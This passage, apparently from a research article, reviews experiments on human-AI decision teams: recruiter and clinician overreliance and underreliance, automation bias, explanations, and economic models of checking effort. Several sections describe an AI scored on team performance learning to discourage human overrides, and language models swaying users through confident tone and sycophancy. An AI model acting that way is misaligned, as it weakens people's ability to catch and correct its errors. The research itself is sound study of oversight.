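|---|---|---|---|---|
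| Recruiters' accuracy | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |

Recruiters with the 75 percent AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85 percent AI, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. Recruiters with the 85 percent AI took about as long as those with no AI, so the difference came mostly from the weaker AI slowing people down. Dell'Acqua also measured effort by how many times recruiters clicked to reveal more of an application, which didn't differ significantly between the groups.

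Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters with the better AI were less accurate, and that the best AI for a team may not be the most accurate one. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* repeats this and calls the results "clear and striking." But the accuracy of their decisions differed by only one percentage point from that of recruiters with the 75 percent AI, which could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.5). The evidence favoring the 75 percent AI is stronger on a ten-point score that also counts how confident recruiters were in each decision, though the difference is only about 0.2 points and borderline significant (p between 0.05 and 0.06).

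Collins compares the recruiters with the AI alone. Those with the 75 percent AI scored about the same as it would have alone, while those with the 85 percent AI scored about 11 points lower than it would have. Because the recruiters with the 85 percent AI would have done better by accepting all its recommendations, Collins thinks they deferred to it too little, and that employers should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one.

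The figures for the 85 percent AI support him. Because the decisions were yes-or-no, we can use the recruiters' accuracy and how often they followed the AI to estimate how many overrides fixed an error and how many made one. In every 100 decisions, they overrode this AI about 26 times, fixing about 8 errors and making about 18. The same calculation for the 75 percent AI gives about 24 errors fixed and 23 made. These counts are rough, because people who were right 72 percent of the time alone are unlikely to have caught nearly all of that AI's 25 errors.

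The behavior of recruiters given the 99 percent accurate AI also supports Collins. They knew how accurate it was but still overrode about 15 percent of its recommendations, and nearly all of those overrides were wrong. The acceptance rule can't explain this, because disagreeing lowered their chance of a bonus. Perhaps they felt it was their job to judge the applications themselves.

Dell'Acqua asks which AI an employer should provide if a recruiter will make the decision. The experiment shows that ten extra points of AI accuracy didn't make the recruiters' decisions noticeably better, but it is only weak evidence that the extra accuracy made them worse. Collins asks whether the recruiter should make the decision at all. The answer seems to be no for this task, where recruiters had little information about each candidate and no interview. A recruiter who knew something about the candidates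 that the AI didn't might have been more useful.

Collins also doubts that the accuracy result would replicate. The instructions described the two AIs with different words as well as different percentages. For example, they said the better AI had been performing "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the weaker one had been performing "well" and made "some." So we can't tell whether recruiters reacted to the numbers or to the words. He is more optimistic that the results on time and effort would replicate.

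### Why an employer might choose a less reliable AI

Economists had already asked whether an employer should give people the best AI available. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, model an employer who must choose among several projects without knowing which is best. A worker can identify the best project by making an effort, and the AI identifies it with a fixed probability, called its reliability. The employer decides whether the worker or the AI has the final say.

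If the AI has the final say, the worker's effort matters only when the AI fails to find an answer. The more reliable the AI is, the less often that happens, and the less effort she puts in. If she has the final say, she works harder because her own findings always count, but she still puts in less effort when she can fall back on a good AI.

In one of their examples, the worker's effort under the AI's authority equals one minus the AI's reliability, and her effort is also her chance of finding the answer. Suppose the project she would pick is worth 0.8 to the employer, and the one the AI would pick is worth 1. The employer's expected payoff is then

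reliability + (1 − reliability)² × 0.8

Without an AI, the worker makes the full effort and the employer gets 0.8. With an AI that is 50 percent reliable, she makes half the effort and the employer gets only 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.7. The AI helps the employer only if it is more than 75 percent reliable. At 90 percent, the employer gets about 0.91.

If two AIs are both less than 37.5 percent reliable, the employer does better with the less reliable one. Athey and colleagues show that this can happen when the worker's effort responds strongly to the AI's reliability and she wants roughly what the employer wants. If she would choose projects that are of little use to the employer, the employer always does better with a more reliable AI. They also describe an "antagonistic" AI, which the employer biases toward projects the worker dislikes so that she will work harder to find a better one.

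The result doesn't carry over directly to checking. In the basic model, an AI that hasn't found the best project recommends nothing, so the worker fills gaps and never has to catch an error. In the example, the argument for a worse AI no longer holds once the AI is fairly reliable. An employer with a strong AI would do better to change the worker's incentives than to weaken the AI. Athey told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) that organizations need to change how they motivate people when AI does part of the job.

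### In what sense this is an equilibrium

Economists call a situation an equilibrium when nobody in it could do better by changing only their own behavior. A rubber-stamp equilibrium involves two parties, the person who approves the AI's answers and the designer who builds the AI and its interface.

Suppose the AI's error rate is 1 percent. As before, the person would catch half of the errors, has 0.10 at stake and values the effort of a check at 0.002. Since a check is worth only 0.0005 to her, she approves everything and the team scores 99. To raise the score, the designer could make checking easier, for example by highlighting the part of the scan that led to the diagnosis. But unless that effort falls to a quarter of what it was, she still approves everything. A small reduction in the AI's error rate, to 0.9 percent, raises the score to 99.1. A designer who tries small changes and keeps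 those that raise the score will therefore keep improvements to the AI and discard changes that make checking easier. Each improvement in the AI then gives the person even less reason to check.

A large enough change could get her to check, but her checking would add at most half a point to the score, and less if she raised false alarms. The designer may well find it cheaper to get that half point by improving the AI.

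It can be an equilibrium for the doctor not to check the AI, even if that's bad for other people. The hospital still pays her to catch errors, and patients may believe that she does. The interests of the hospital and patients would affect the outcome only if they changed what the doctor or the designer gains.

People also don't necessarily behave as the equilibrium predicts. The recruiters were far from approving everything, even with an AI that was almost always right. But they saw only 40 recommendations each, and someone who sees thousands may lose the habit of disagreeing.

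### What would get the person to check again

An employer could get the person to check by raising her stakes, either through pay or by holding her responsible for errors. In the example, she would need at least 0.40 at stake on each answer, four times as much as she has now. Huang and colleagues find that rewarding people for checking leads more of them to check when the employer can see them do it. In an experiment by Holstein and colleagues, paying people extra for solving problems themselves changed how much they relied on an AI.

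Making checks easier would also help if each person decided alone, but people notice what their colleagues do. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) describes a simulation in which workers are more likely to use AI answers without checking when they see others do so. Making checks easier wasn't enough to undo the overreliance, because workers kept copying each other. Overreliance fell when workers could see colleagues checking or were made less inclined to copy. The simulation keeps the AI's quality fixed and simplifies checking, so it suggests which measures might work but not how well.

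Visible errors remind the person that the AI can be wrong. Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people complete six programming tasks with a coding agent, an AI that writes and edits code by itself. On some tasks the agent's code visibly failed automatic checks, and on others it contained a hidden defect that the checks didn't detect. When a task with a hidden defect came straight after a visible failure, participants fixed the defect in 12 of 24 tasks. When one task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in only 1 of 11. Those 11 tasks came from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

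Showing people their results may have a more lasting effect. Participants fixed 28 percent of the hidden defects in the first half of the session. They then saw how their solutions had done, and in the second half they fixed 51 percent, though practice may explain some of the improvement. Their confidence in their work stayed about the same.

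## What happens when an AI is trained or chosen by its team score

A designer who keeps every change that raises the team score has no reason to ask why the score rose. The AI may have become more accurate, or its mistakes may have become easier to spot, so people correct more of them. Or people may override it less often, perhaps because it sounds more confident or because overriding it takes more clicks.

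### Fewer overrides, higher score

The team score is the AI-alone score plus the overrides that fix errors minus the overrides that introduce them. When the harmful overrides are more common, cutting both kinds in the same proportion raises the score. In the recruiter experiment, people with the 85 percent AI fixed about 8 errors and made about 18 in every 100 decisions, so they got about 75 right. Suppose a new interface halves both kinds of override. The recruiters now fix 4 errors and make 9, so the score rises to 80 even though they catch half as many of the AI's errors. If they stop overriding altogether, the score reaches the AI's own 85, which is the most this method can achieve.

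Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) show in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* how this could work with language models. They analyzed ChatBench, an experiment in which crowd workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Their sample has 315 workers who answered each question alone, then saw a model's answer and could change their own. Some workers saw answers from GPT-4o and others from Llama-3.1-8b, a much smaller model, both from 2024. Alone, the workers were right 61 percent of the time.

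| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 88.4% | 78.7% |
| Team | 85.1% | 79.5% |
| Uplift over the AI alone | −3.3 | +0.8 |

A designer who chose between these models by team score would pick GPT-4o, and users would get more right answers. But the workers made GPT-4o's answers worse on balance, while they left Llama's about as accurate as before (the 0.8 difference could easily be chance).

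When a worker's first answer differed from GPT-4o's, the worker switched to GPT-4o's answer about 70 percent of the time. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that picks whichever answer is more likely to be right, given the worker's stated confidence and how often the model gets that question right. The rule followed GPT-4o in about 92 percent of disagreements and raised the team score to 87.7 percent. Accepting every GPT-4o answer would have raised it to 88.4 percent.

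With Llama, the simulated rule scored 1.4 points below the real workers. Kong and colleagues think this is because the workers could read the model's answer and judge its reasoning, which the rule couldn't do. So the workers added something with the weaker model, and a designer who pushed them to follow such a rule would have lost that contribution.

### What explanations did

Designers often add explanations to an AI's answers in the hope that people will notice when the reasoning is wrong. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) pointed out a problem with the studies that seemed to support this. The AI in those studies was much more accurate than the people, and it also beat the team. In one study on spotting deceptive reviews, people alone got 51.1 percent right, the AI alone 87.0 percent and the team 74.6 percent. Anything that made people accept more of the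 AI's answers would have raised that team's score, whether or not it helped them judge the answers.

Bansal and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which the AI was about as accurate as the people. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers for three tasks: classifying beer reviews as positive or negative, classifying book reviews the same way, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right 84 percent of the time on both kinds of review and 65 percent on the logic questions. In the review tasks, workers earned an extra bonus if they got more than 90 percent right, which they couldn't do by copying the AI.

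Some workers saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions. On the beer reviews, workers who saw only the answer and confidence got 89 percent right, compared with 82 percent for people alone and 84 percent for the AI alone. These teams also beat both solo scores on the other two tasks. Adding explanations didn't improve the team scores. On the beer reviews, teams with explanations got 88 percent right, and the difference from 89 could easily be chance.

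On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations led people to make fewer harmful overrides, which raised their accuracy when the AI was right, and fewer correcting overrides, which lowered it when the AI was wrong. The two effects roughly canceled out. If the AI had been much more accurate than the people, most of their overrides would probably have been harmful, and the same explanations could have raised the team score. A researcher might then have concluded that explanations help people catch errors, even though people were catching fewer of them.

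The book reviews were an exception, because explanations there helped people when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on that task were obvious to people, who then learned to rely on it less. The researchers also tried explanations that argued for two different answers when the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but doubting its answer only helps if they can find the right one, and the team score didn't rise significantly.

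The experiment used text classifiers older than current language models, which write their own explanations and may be more persuasive. In *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) list features of language models that can lead people to rely on them too much, such as a confident tone, fluent writing, and sycophancy (a tendency to agree with the user). But they found only a few studies that measured reliance on these models, and those asked people to judge whether factual statements were true. ChatBench compared two models, not answers with and without explanations. So there is good reason to suspect that explanations from current models also make people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, but Bansal and colleagues tested only older systems.

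### When a less accurate AI is a better teammate

Choosing the most accurate AI doesn't always give the best team score. Suppose a doctor is right 95 percent of the time, accepts the AI's diagnosis when it is confident, and makes her own when it isn't. One AI is confident about 50 patients in 100 and right about all of them, and is right about 40 of the other 50. A second AI is confident about 70 patients and right about all of them, but is right about only 10 of the other 30. The first AI scores 90 alone and 97.5 with the doctor. The second scores 80 alone but 98.5 with the doctor, and she has to diagnose only 30 patients herself instead of 50. The AI's mistakes on patients it is unsure about don't affect the team score, because she ignores its answers there.

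Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, trained AIs with this in mind. They assumed that a person follows the acceptance rule from the effort model described earlier, but compares her own accuracy with the AI's confidence in each case. A right answer is worth 1, a wrong one is worth −1, and she loses 0.5 whenever she solves a case herself. If she is always right when she solves a case herself, she accepts any answer in which the AI is at least 75 percent confident.

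Researchers found that the most accurate AI isn't always the best teammate. They trained AIs in the usual way, then retrained them to maximize the team's expected payoff, using two artificial datasets and four real ones on lending, reoffending and deaths in hospital. No people took part. On one artificial dataset, retraining lowered the AI's accuracy from 85.8 percent to about 69 percent but raised the team's actual payoff from 0.593 to 0.654.

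On all four real datasets, though, the team's actual payoff fell. The problem was that the training target depended on the probability the AI gave to the right answer. When the person accepts a right answer, the payoff is 1 whether the AI was 80 or 99 percent sure of it. But the training target counted these as 0.60 and 0.98, so an AI could score better by becoming more confident in answers that were already right. On one of the lending datasets, the retrained AI became unsure about everything instead. The simulated person then did all the work herself, and the payoff fell from 0.575 to 0.5.

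Bansal and colleagues first suspected that the training had got stuck. They made simpler versions of the datasets and searched exhaustively for the best AI, but expected payoff still rose while actual payoff usually fell. They defend expected payoff as the standard basis for decisions under uncertainty, and it rewards an AI for giving accurate probabilities, which actual payoff doesn't.

On the datasets examined most closely, the retrained AIs also made more high-confidence predictions. Real people may check these predictions less. In a fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), people put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction.

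The argument for a less accurate AI gets weaker as the AI's accuracy rises further above the person's. With the same costs and stakes, a person who is right only 80 percent of the time would accept any answer in which the AI is at least 55 percent confident. On a yes-or-no question, the AI's confidence can't be below 50 percent, so she would accept almost every answer, and the team score would be close to the AI's own accuracy. Making the AI less accurate when it is unsure would then leave the team with fewer right answers. Bansal and colleagues found larger gains with less accurate people, but measured them by expected payoff, which rewards confidence itself.

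### Training an AI on what the person doesn't know

Another reason to prefer a less accurate AI is that it may have information the person lacks. Alex Moehring, an economist who has studied how radiologists use AI, discussed this with Krass (2025) in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them*. A radiologist and an AI look at the same X-ray, but radiologists treat the AI's reading as separate evidence and so count the same evidence twice. Moehring suggests training the AI to focus on information the person isn't already using, which he offers in the interview as an idea for future tools, not as something he has tested. Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* reports his view that a slightly weaker AI of this kind can sometimes improve the team.

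Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, provide a mathematical model of the double counting. Suppose a doctor has to estimate a number, such as the size of a tumor. She starts with general knowledge worth one unit of information, which the AI also has, and her examination gives her one more. If nobody counts anything twice, the average squared error is 1 divided by the total number of units, so hers is 1/2. A doctor who doesn't realize that the AI shares some of her information has an error of

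1/T + 2 × shared units/T²

where T is the number of units she thinks she has, which is the general knowledge plus her own units plus the AI's. Here is what the formula gives for three AIs.

| AI's units | Shared with the doctor | AI's error alone | Team's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.375 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.286 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.280 |

The AI with 1.5 units is worse alone than the one with 2, but it makes a much better team. The doctor reduces its error from 0.400 to 0.286, whereas she increases the error of the 2-unit AI.

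The independent AI's advantage disappears if the other AI is strong enough. The 3-unit AI has a slightly lower team error than the independent one, and its error is even lower without the doctor. Amin and colleagues prove that whenever there is some overlap, a capable enough AI does better alone than with a person who double-counts. They conclude that AI alone will eventually outperform the team if AI improves and people don't get better at using it.

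Even when an AI and a person have entirely separate information, the AI can score higher alone than the team does if the person gives its answers too little weight. In ChatBench, Kong and colleagues estimate that workers gave the AI's evidence only about 0.285 of the weight it deserved. If the invented doctor, who is right 80 percent of the time, gave that little weight to an AI with separate information, their formula implies that the AI alone would beat the team once it was more than about 90 percent accurate. If she gave it at least half the weight it deserved, the team would always do better than the AI alone.

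Kong and colleagues also estimated how much of each model's evidence the workers already had. It was about 7 percent for GPT-4o and 13 percent for Llama, so there was little double counting to remove. GPT-4o was both more accurate and more independent of the workers, so a designer choosing between the two models didn't have to sacrifice accuracy for independence. The overlap was about 20 percent in mathematics, about 4 percent in physics, and close to zero in moral reasoning.

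### High scores without cooperation in a cooking game

In diagnosis, we can compare the team's answer with the AI's. In a game where two players act at the same time, there may be no single AI answer to compare, so researchers need another way to tell whether the players worked together. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025) studied Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soups in a shared kitchen before time runs out. Both players get the same reward for each soup.

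Their measure, constructive interdependence, counts useful hand-offs, such as when one player puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up and cooks it. A hand-off counts only if the object ends up in a delivered soup and the players weren't just passing it back and forth.

The study recruited 36 students, five of them for a pilot, to play with four kinds of AI agent that other researchers had trained to cooperate with unfamiliar partners. In one kitchen, the players needed each other's help to make soup, while in the other, each could make it alone. Reward and useful hand-offs were strongly correlated in the first kitchen (r = 0.81) but only weakly in the second (r = 0.19).

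| Agent | Reward, help optional | Useful hand-offs, help optional | Reward, help required | Useful hand-offs, help required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.9 | 56.9 | 11.4 |
| MEP | 50.0 | 0.9 | 44.1 | 8.7 |
| HSP | 41.1 | 1.4 | 60.6 | 12.1 |
| FCP | 22.6 | 1.0 | 35.3 | 7.1 |

People tried to cooperate in the kitchen where help was optional, but the agents failed to take up 70 to 98 percent of the hand-offs people started there, compared with 37 to 41 percent where help was required.

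These numbers don't show who did the work. An agent may have made most of the soups or, as Biswas and colleagues worry, a person may have made up for a poor agent. Having few hand-offs isn't necessarily bad, since two cooks can work well side by side. The experiment does establish that a high joint reward is weak evidence of cooperation when one player could do the job alone. The same is true when a doctor approves an AI's diagnosis, because the AI can produce an answer without the doctor.

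Biswas and colleagues then retrained three of the four kinds of agent with an extra reward for useful hand-offs. Hand-offs increased during training, but the reward for soups stayed about the same, so a designer who looked only at the soups would have had no reason to prefer the agents that cooperated more. The experiments were preliminary and used simulated partners, so they don't establish that people would find the retrained agents better to work with.

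### Whether this is Goodhart's law

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops tracking its goal once people optimize it. Whether this happens to the team score depends on the goal. If an employer only wants right decisions, halving the recruiters' overrides is a real improvement, because it raises the number of right decisions from 75 to 80.

If the goal is for a person to catch the AI's errors, Goodhart's law does apply, because the change that raises the score from 75 to 80 also halves the number of errors recruiters catch. The retrained AIs in Bansal and colleagues' simulations are an even clearer case, because on the real datasets the training target usually rose while the payoff it was meant to represent fell.

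None of these experiments trained an AI on real people's scores. The simulated person always followed the acceptance rule, and the Overcooked agents learned from simulated partners. The prediction that such training would teach an AI to discourage people from overriding it therefore rests on the arithmetic and on evidence that explanations can make people more likely to accept wrong answers.

Targeting the team's uplift over the AI alone wouldn't remove the problem. Discouraging overrides would still raise the recruiters' uplift from −10 to zero. A designer could also raise the uplift by choosing a weaker AI, as the ChatBench workers' results with Llama and GPT-4o suggest.

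## Evidence from medical diagnosis

In seven studies, researchers recorded what clinicians thought before an AI's answer could influence them. Across these studies, clinicians who disagreed with the AI kept their own answer 63 percent of the time, so the results don't support the idea that clinicians almost always defer to AI. But in other experiments, clinicians followed bad advice on cases that they could handle alone.

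### Seven studies that counted changes of mind

Campagner and colleagues used data from seven clinical studies published between 2022 and 2025 to test their conditions for a human-AI team to beat the AI alone. In each study, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then made a final diagnosis. Three digits describe each decision, one for each of these diagnoses, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. In one study, 12 radiologists looked for knee injuries on MRI scans.

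| Pattern | Radiologist's first answer | AI's answer | Final answer | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | Right | Right | Right | 947 |
| 000 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 82 |
| 011 | Wrong | Right | Right | 46 |
| 010 | Wrong | Right | Wrong | 238 |
| 101 | Right | Wrong | Right | 202 |
| 100 | Right | Wrong | Wrong | 21 |
| 110 | Right | Right | Wrong | 11 |
| 001 | Wrong | Wrong | Right | 1 |

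The radiologists and the AI disagreed in 507 cases, shown in the four middle patterns of the table. In 284 of them, the radiologist was wrong at first and the AI was right, but the radiologist switched to the AI's answer only 46 times. In the other 223, the radiologist was right at first and the AI was wrong, and the radiologist switched to the wrong answer 21 times. Across both groups, these radiologists kept their first answer 87 percent of the time.

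The same counts for all seven studies show how much clinicians vary. The last two columns give the share of disagreements in which clinicians switched to the AI's answer.

| Study | Clinician alone | AI alone | Team | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46 of 284 (16%) | 21 of 223 (9%) |
| Heart tracings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 of 173 (41%) | 12 of 83 (14%) |
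| Bleeding risk, endoscopy | 73% | 83% | 78% | 376 of 1,025 (37%) | 75 of 485 (15%) |
| Inflammatory lesions, endoscopy | 78% | 81% | 80% | 184 of 534 (34%) | 61 of 397 (15%) |
| Ulcerative colitis, endoscopy | 83% | 80% | 84% | 174 of 519 (34%) | 141 of 635 (22%) |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 38 of 47 (81%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| Colorectal lesions, endoscopy | 77% | 73% | 80% | 827 of 1,078 (77%) | 540 of 1,494 (36%) |

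In every study, the clinicians switched more often when the AI was right than when it was wrong, so they had some ability to tell good advice from bad, though very little in the knee study. Overall, they took 47 percent of the right advice and 25 percent of the wrong advice.

The team beat both the clinicians and the AI in three of the seven studies, on colitis, spinal X-rays and colorectal lesions. In all three, the clinicians were at least slightly more accurate than the AI alone, which fits the pattern in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis. The biggest gain, 9 points on spinal X-rays, comes from only 288 decisions about 12 images, so it may not hold up in a larger study.

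The colorectal study shows that how often the AI misleads people can be a poor measure of a team's performance. Its 21 endoscopists, who diagnosed lesions from video clips, switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one 540 times, a higher rate than in any of the other six studies. But they also used the AI to correct 827 of their own errors, so the team scored 3 points higher than the endoscopists alone. It scored 7 points higher than the AI alone because the endoscopists kept their right answer 954 times when the AI was wrong.

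### Testing the "dominance trap"

Campagner and colleagues call the four failures a "dominance trap." They suggest that clinicians working with an AI much better than they are may come to rely on it too much and stop correcting its errors. Fewer than half of the overrides in those four studies were right, but that can happen because clinicians correct too few of the AI's errors or because they reject too many of its right answers.

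In the four studies where the team did no better than the AI alone, clinicians disagreed with the AI 3,204 times and kept their first answer in 2,358 of those cases, or 74 percent. They also resisted the AI's errors more often than clinicians in the three successful studies. When they were right at first and the AI was wrong, they kept the right answer 86 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent in the successful studies.

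Their weakness was rejecting good advice. When they were wrong at first and the AI was right, they switched 34 percent of the time in the four failures and 63 percent of the time in the three successes. In the failures, they gave 1,339 wrong answers by rejecting correct advice (underreliance) and 169 by accepting wrong advice, a ratio of almost eight to one. Full deference to the AI would have raised the team's score in all four studies, by about half a point for inflammatory lesions and by 3 to 6 points in the others.

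The AI's accuracy also matters because the earlier rule for when overriding the AI improves the score gets harder to meet as the AI's lead grows. The knee radiologists kept their own answer in 91 percent of the disagreements where they were right and 84 percent of those where they were wrong. The first rate is 1.08 times the second, but it would have had to be 1.27 times the second for them to match the AI's score. Teams can fail even when the AI's lead is small, since it was only about 3 to 4 points in two of the four failures.

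This evidence doesn't rule out the trap, because the clinicians had to commit to a diagnosis before they saw the AI's and so couldn't skip examining the scan. The trap may appear when doctors see the AI's diagnosis as soon as they open the scan.

The kind of AI used may also explain the failures. Five of the seven studies, including all four failures, used a simulated AI, whose answers the researchers had arranged in advance. The two studies with a real AI, on spinal X-rays and colorectal lesions, were the ones where clinicians took most of the right advice. Perhaps clinicians trust a real product more, or perhaps experts recognize its mistakes more easily than mistakes assigned by researchers. With only two real systems, we can't tell.

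Clinicians also rejected a lot of correct advice in another study, which its researchers defended in a 2024 reply to comments by Rosenbacke and colleagues. The researchers counted 359 cases in which the physician disagreed with a correct AI. In 170 of them, the physician's final diagnosis was still wrong. When the AI also explained its answer, the number fell only to 160.

### Physicians who scored below a language model

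Underreliance can also happen with language models. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues ran a randomized trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024). Half could use GPT-4, a model that is now outdated, as well as their usual reference sources, and the other half had only the usual sources. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

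GPT-4 also worked through the cases without a physician. It scored around 90 percent, 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who didn't have it. A physician who had submitted the model's answers unchanged would probably have outscored most of the physicians who consulted it.

The scores don't show why physicians who had access to a better answer didn't use it. A physician might have rejected the model's answer, asked the model only about a detail, or not asked it at all. The seven studies in Campagner and colleagues' data avoid this problem because every clinician saw the AI's answer.

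A small average effect can also hide larger effects in opposite directions. In a randomized study, *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians* (2021), an AI program gave physicians a list of possible diagnoses. Physicians got 57.4 percent of diagnoses right with the list and 56.3 percent without it. When the list included the right diagnosis, they scored 84.1 percent with it and 72.7 percent without it. When it didn't, they scored 30.7 percent with it and 38.6 percent without it. Neither of the last two differences was statistically significant in a study of this size, but both are in the direction we'd expect if physicians followed the list.

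### When wrong advice pulls clinicians along

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. It leads to overreliance, and researchers usually study it by deliberately giving people wrong advice.

One of the largest effects comes from a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

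| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. This is much closer to rubber-stamping than anything in the seven studies above. The table doesn't show how well the radiologists would have rated the same mammograms without a suggestion, so we can't tell exactly how much of the drop the bad advice caused.

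*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports a study that did measure people without the AI. In it, 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses reviewed 10 past intensive-care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. Sometimes they had no AI, and at other times they saw the AI's estimate of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention, notes it had added to the patient's vital signs, or both.

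The researchers scored participants on how well their ratings separated emergencies from other patients. Compared with having no AI, participants did 53 to 67 percent better when the AI's predictions were most accurate and 96 to 120 percent worse when they were most misleading. A drop of 100 percent means that participants were no more concerned about emergencies than about other patients, and a larger drop means that they were more concerned about the other patients. The algorithm did poorly on some cases that nurses found easy, so nurses should have been able to correct it, but its misleading predictions led them to get those cases wrong too.

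The researchers think the nurses didn't reliably recognize wrong predictions, and that neither laziness nor a decision to hand over the work explains the results. If so, the effort model from earlier can't fully explain overreliance, because someone who is trying to check a prediction can still see the patient differently after reading it. But these figures describe the best and worst predictions, so they don't show whether the AI would help or harm nurses on average, which depends on how often it misleads them.

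Explanations did little to protect clinicians from a biased AI in a survey that Jabbour and colleagues ran in 2022 and early 2023. Clinicians in 13 U.S. states diagnosed written cases with help from an AI, according to *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. Their accuracy fell by about 11 points when the researchers deliberately biased the AI, and by about 9 points when the biased AI also showed an explanation.

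A language model can also mislead physicians who choose to consult it. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) designed a randomized trial to measure this in *Trust or Verify?*. They ran it in Pakistan between June and August 2025 and reported it in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked on six invented cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o if they wanted to. One group got error-free advice, and the other got advice in which the researchers had planted serious errors.

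About 70 percent of each group consulted the advice, and the group whose advice contained planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. So a course on AI didn't fully protect physicians from bad advice. But the comparison group got error-free advice, so the gap combines the harm of bad advice with the benefit of good advice. The trial can't show whether physicians with the flawed advice did worse than they would have alone.

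In 2026, Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested a way to reduce the problem (*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*). They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted serious errors in three of them. Half the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, and a traffic light with a score for each piece of advice, based on ratings from three other language models. The physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

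It isn't clear how much of that gain came from the physicians. A red light might have prompted them to examine the case more carefully, as the researchers wanted, or they might have deferred to the three other models instead of to ChatGPT. To tell these apart, we'd need to know what the models would have scored without a physician.

### A knee study with both effects

One experiment found both automation bias and a large benefit from the AI. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals diagnosed 200 knee MRI scans for a torn ligament, once with an AI's help and once without, at least 14 days apart. The researchers randomly chose which clinicians had the AI first. Accuracy rose from 87.2 percent without the AI to 96.4 percent with it, and the average time per scan fell from 14.0 to 9.4 seconds.

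The clinicians made about 1,020 errors without the AI and 290 with its help. In 132 of the 290, or 45.5 percent, the clinician had been right without the AI but gave a wrong answer when the AI was wrong. The researchers attributed these errors to automation bias. The percentage is high partly because the AI had helped the clinicians avoid most of their other errors. The 132 errors make up 1.7 percent of all 8,000 diagnoses.

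We can also use the published counts to calculate the AI's score on its own, which was about 91 percent, and the clinicians' scores when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

| | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians without the AI | 88% | 77% | 87.2% |
| Clinicians with the AI | 99% | 67% | 96.4% |

The AI lowered the clinicians' scores by about 10 points on the scans it got wrong, but raised them by 11 points on the scans it got right, and there were ten times as many of those. The team beat the AI by about 5 points because clinicians still corrected two thirds of its errors. They could read the patient's medical history, while the AI had only the scan.

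Even 132 is probably too high a count of the errors the AI caused, because clinicians don't always give the same answer when they read a scan twice. In about 60 cases where the AI was wrong, they still went from a wrong answer without it to a right one with it. Subtracting these leaves about 70 extra errors caused by the AI's wrong answers.

The clinicians with the least relevant experience gained the most. Those who weren't specialists in sports medicine improved from 79.0 to 95.5 percent, while the nine experts improved from 96.5 to 98.2 percent. The less experienced clinicians were also more likely to follow the AI when it was wrong. None of the 20 clinicians interviewed afterwards thought the AI had misled them.

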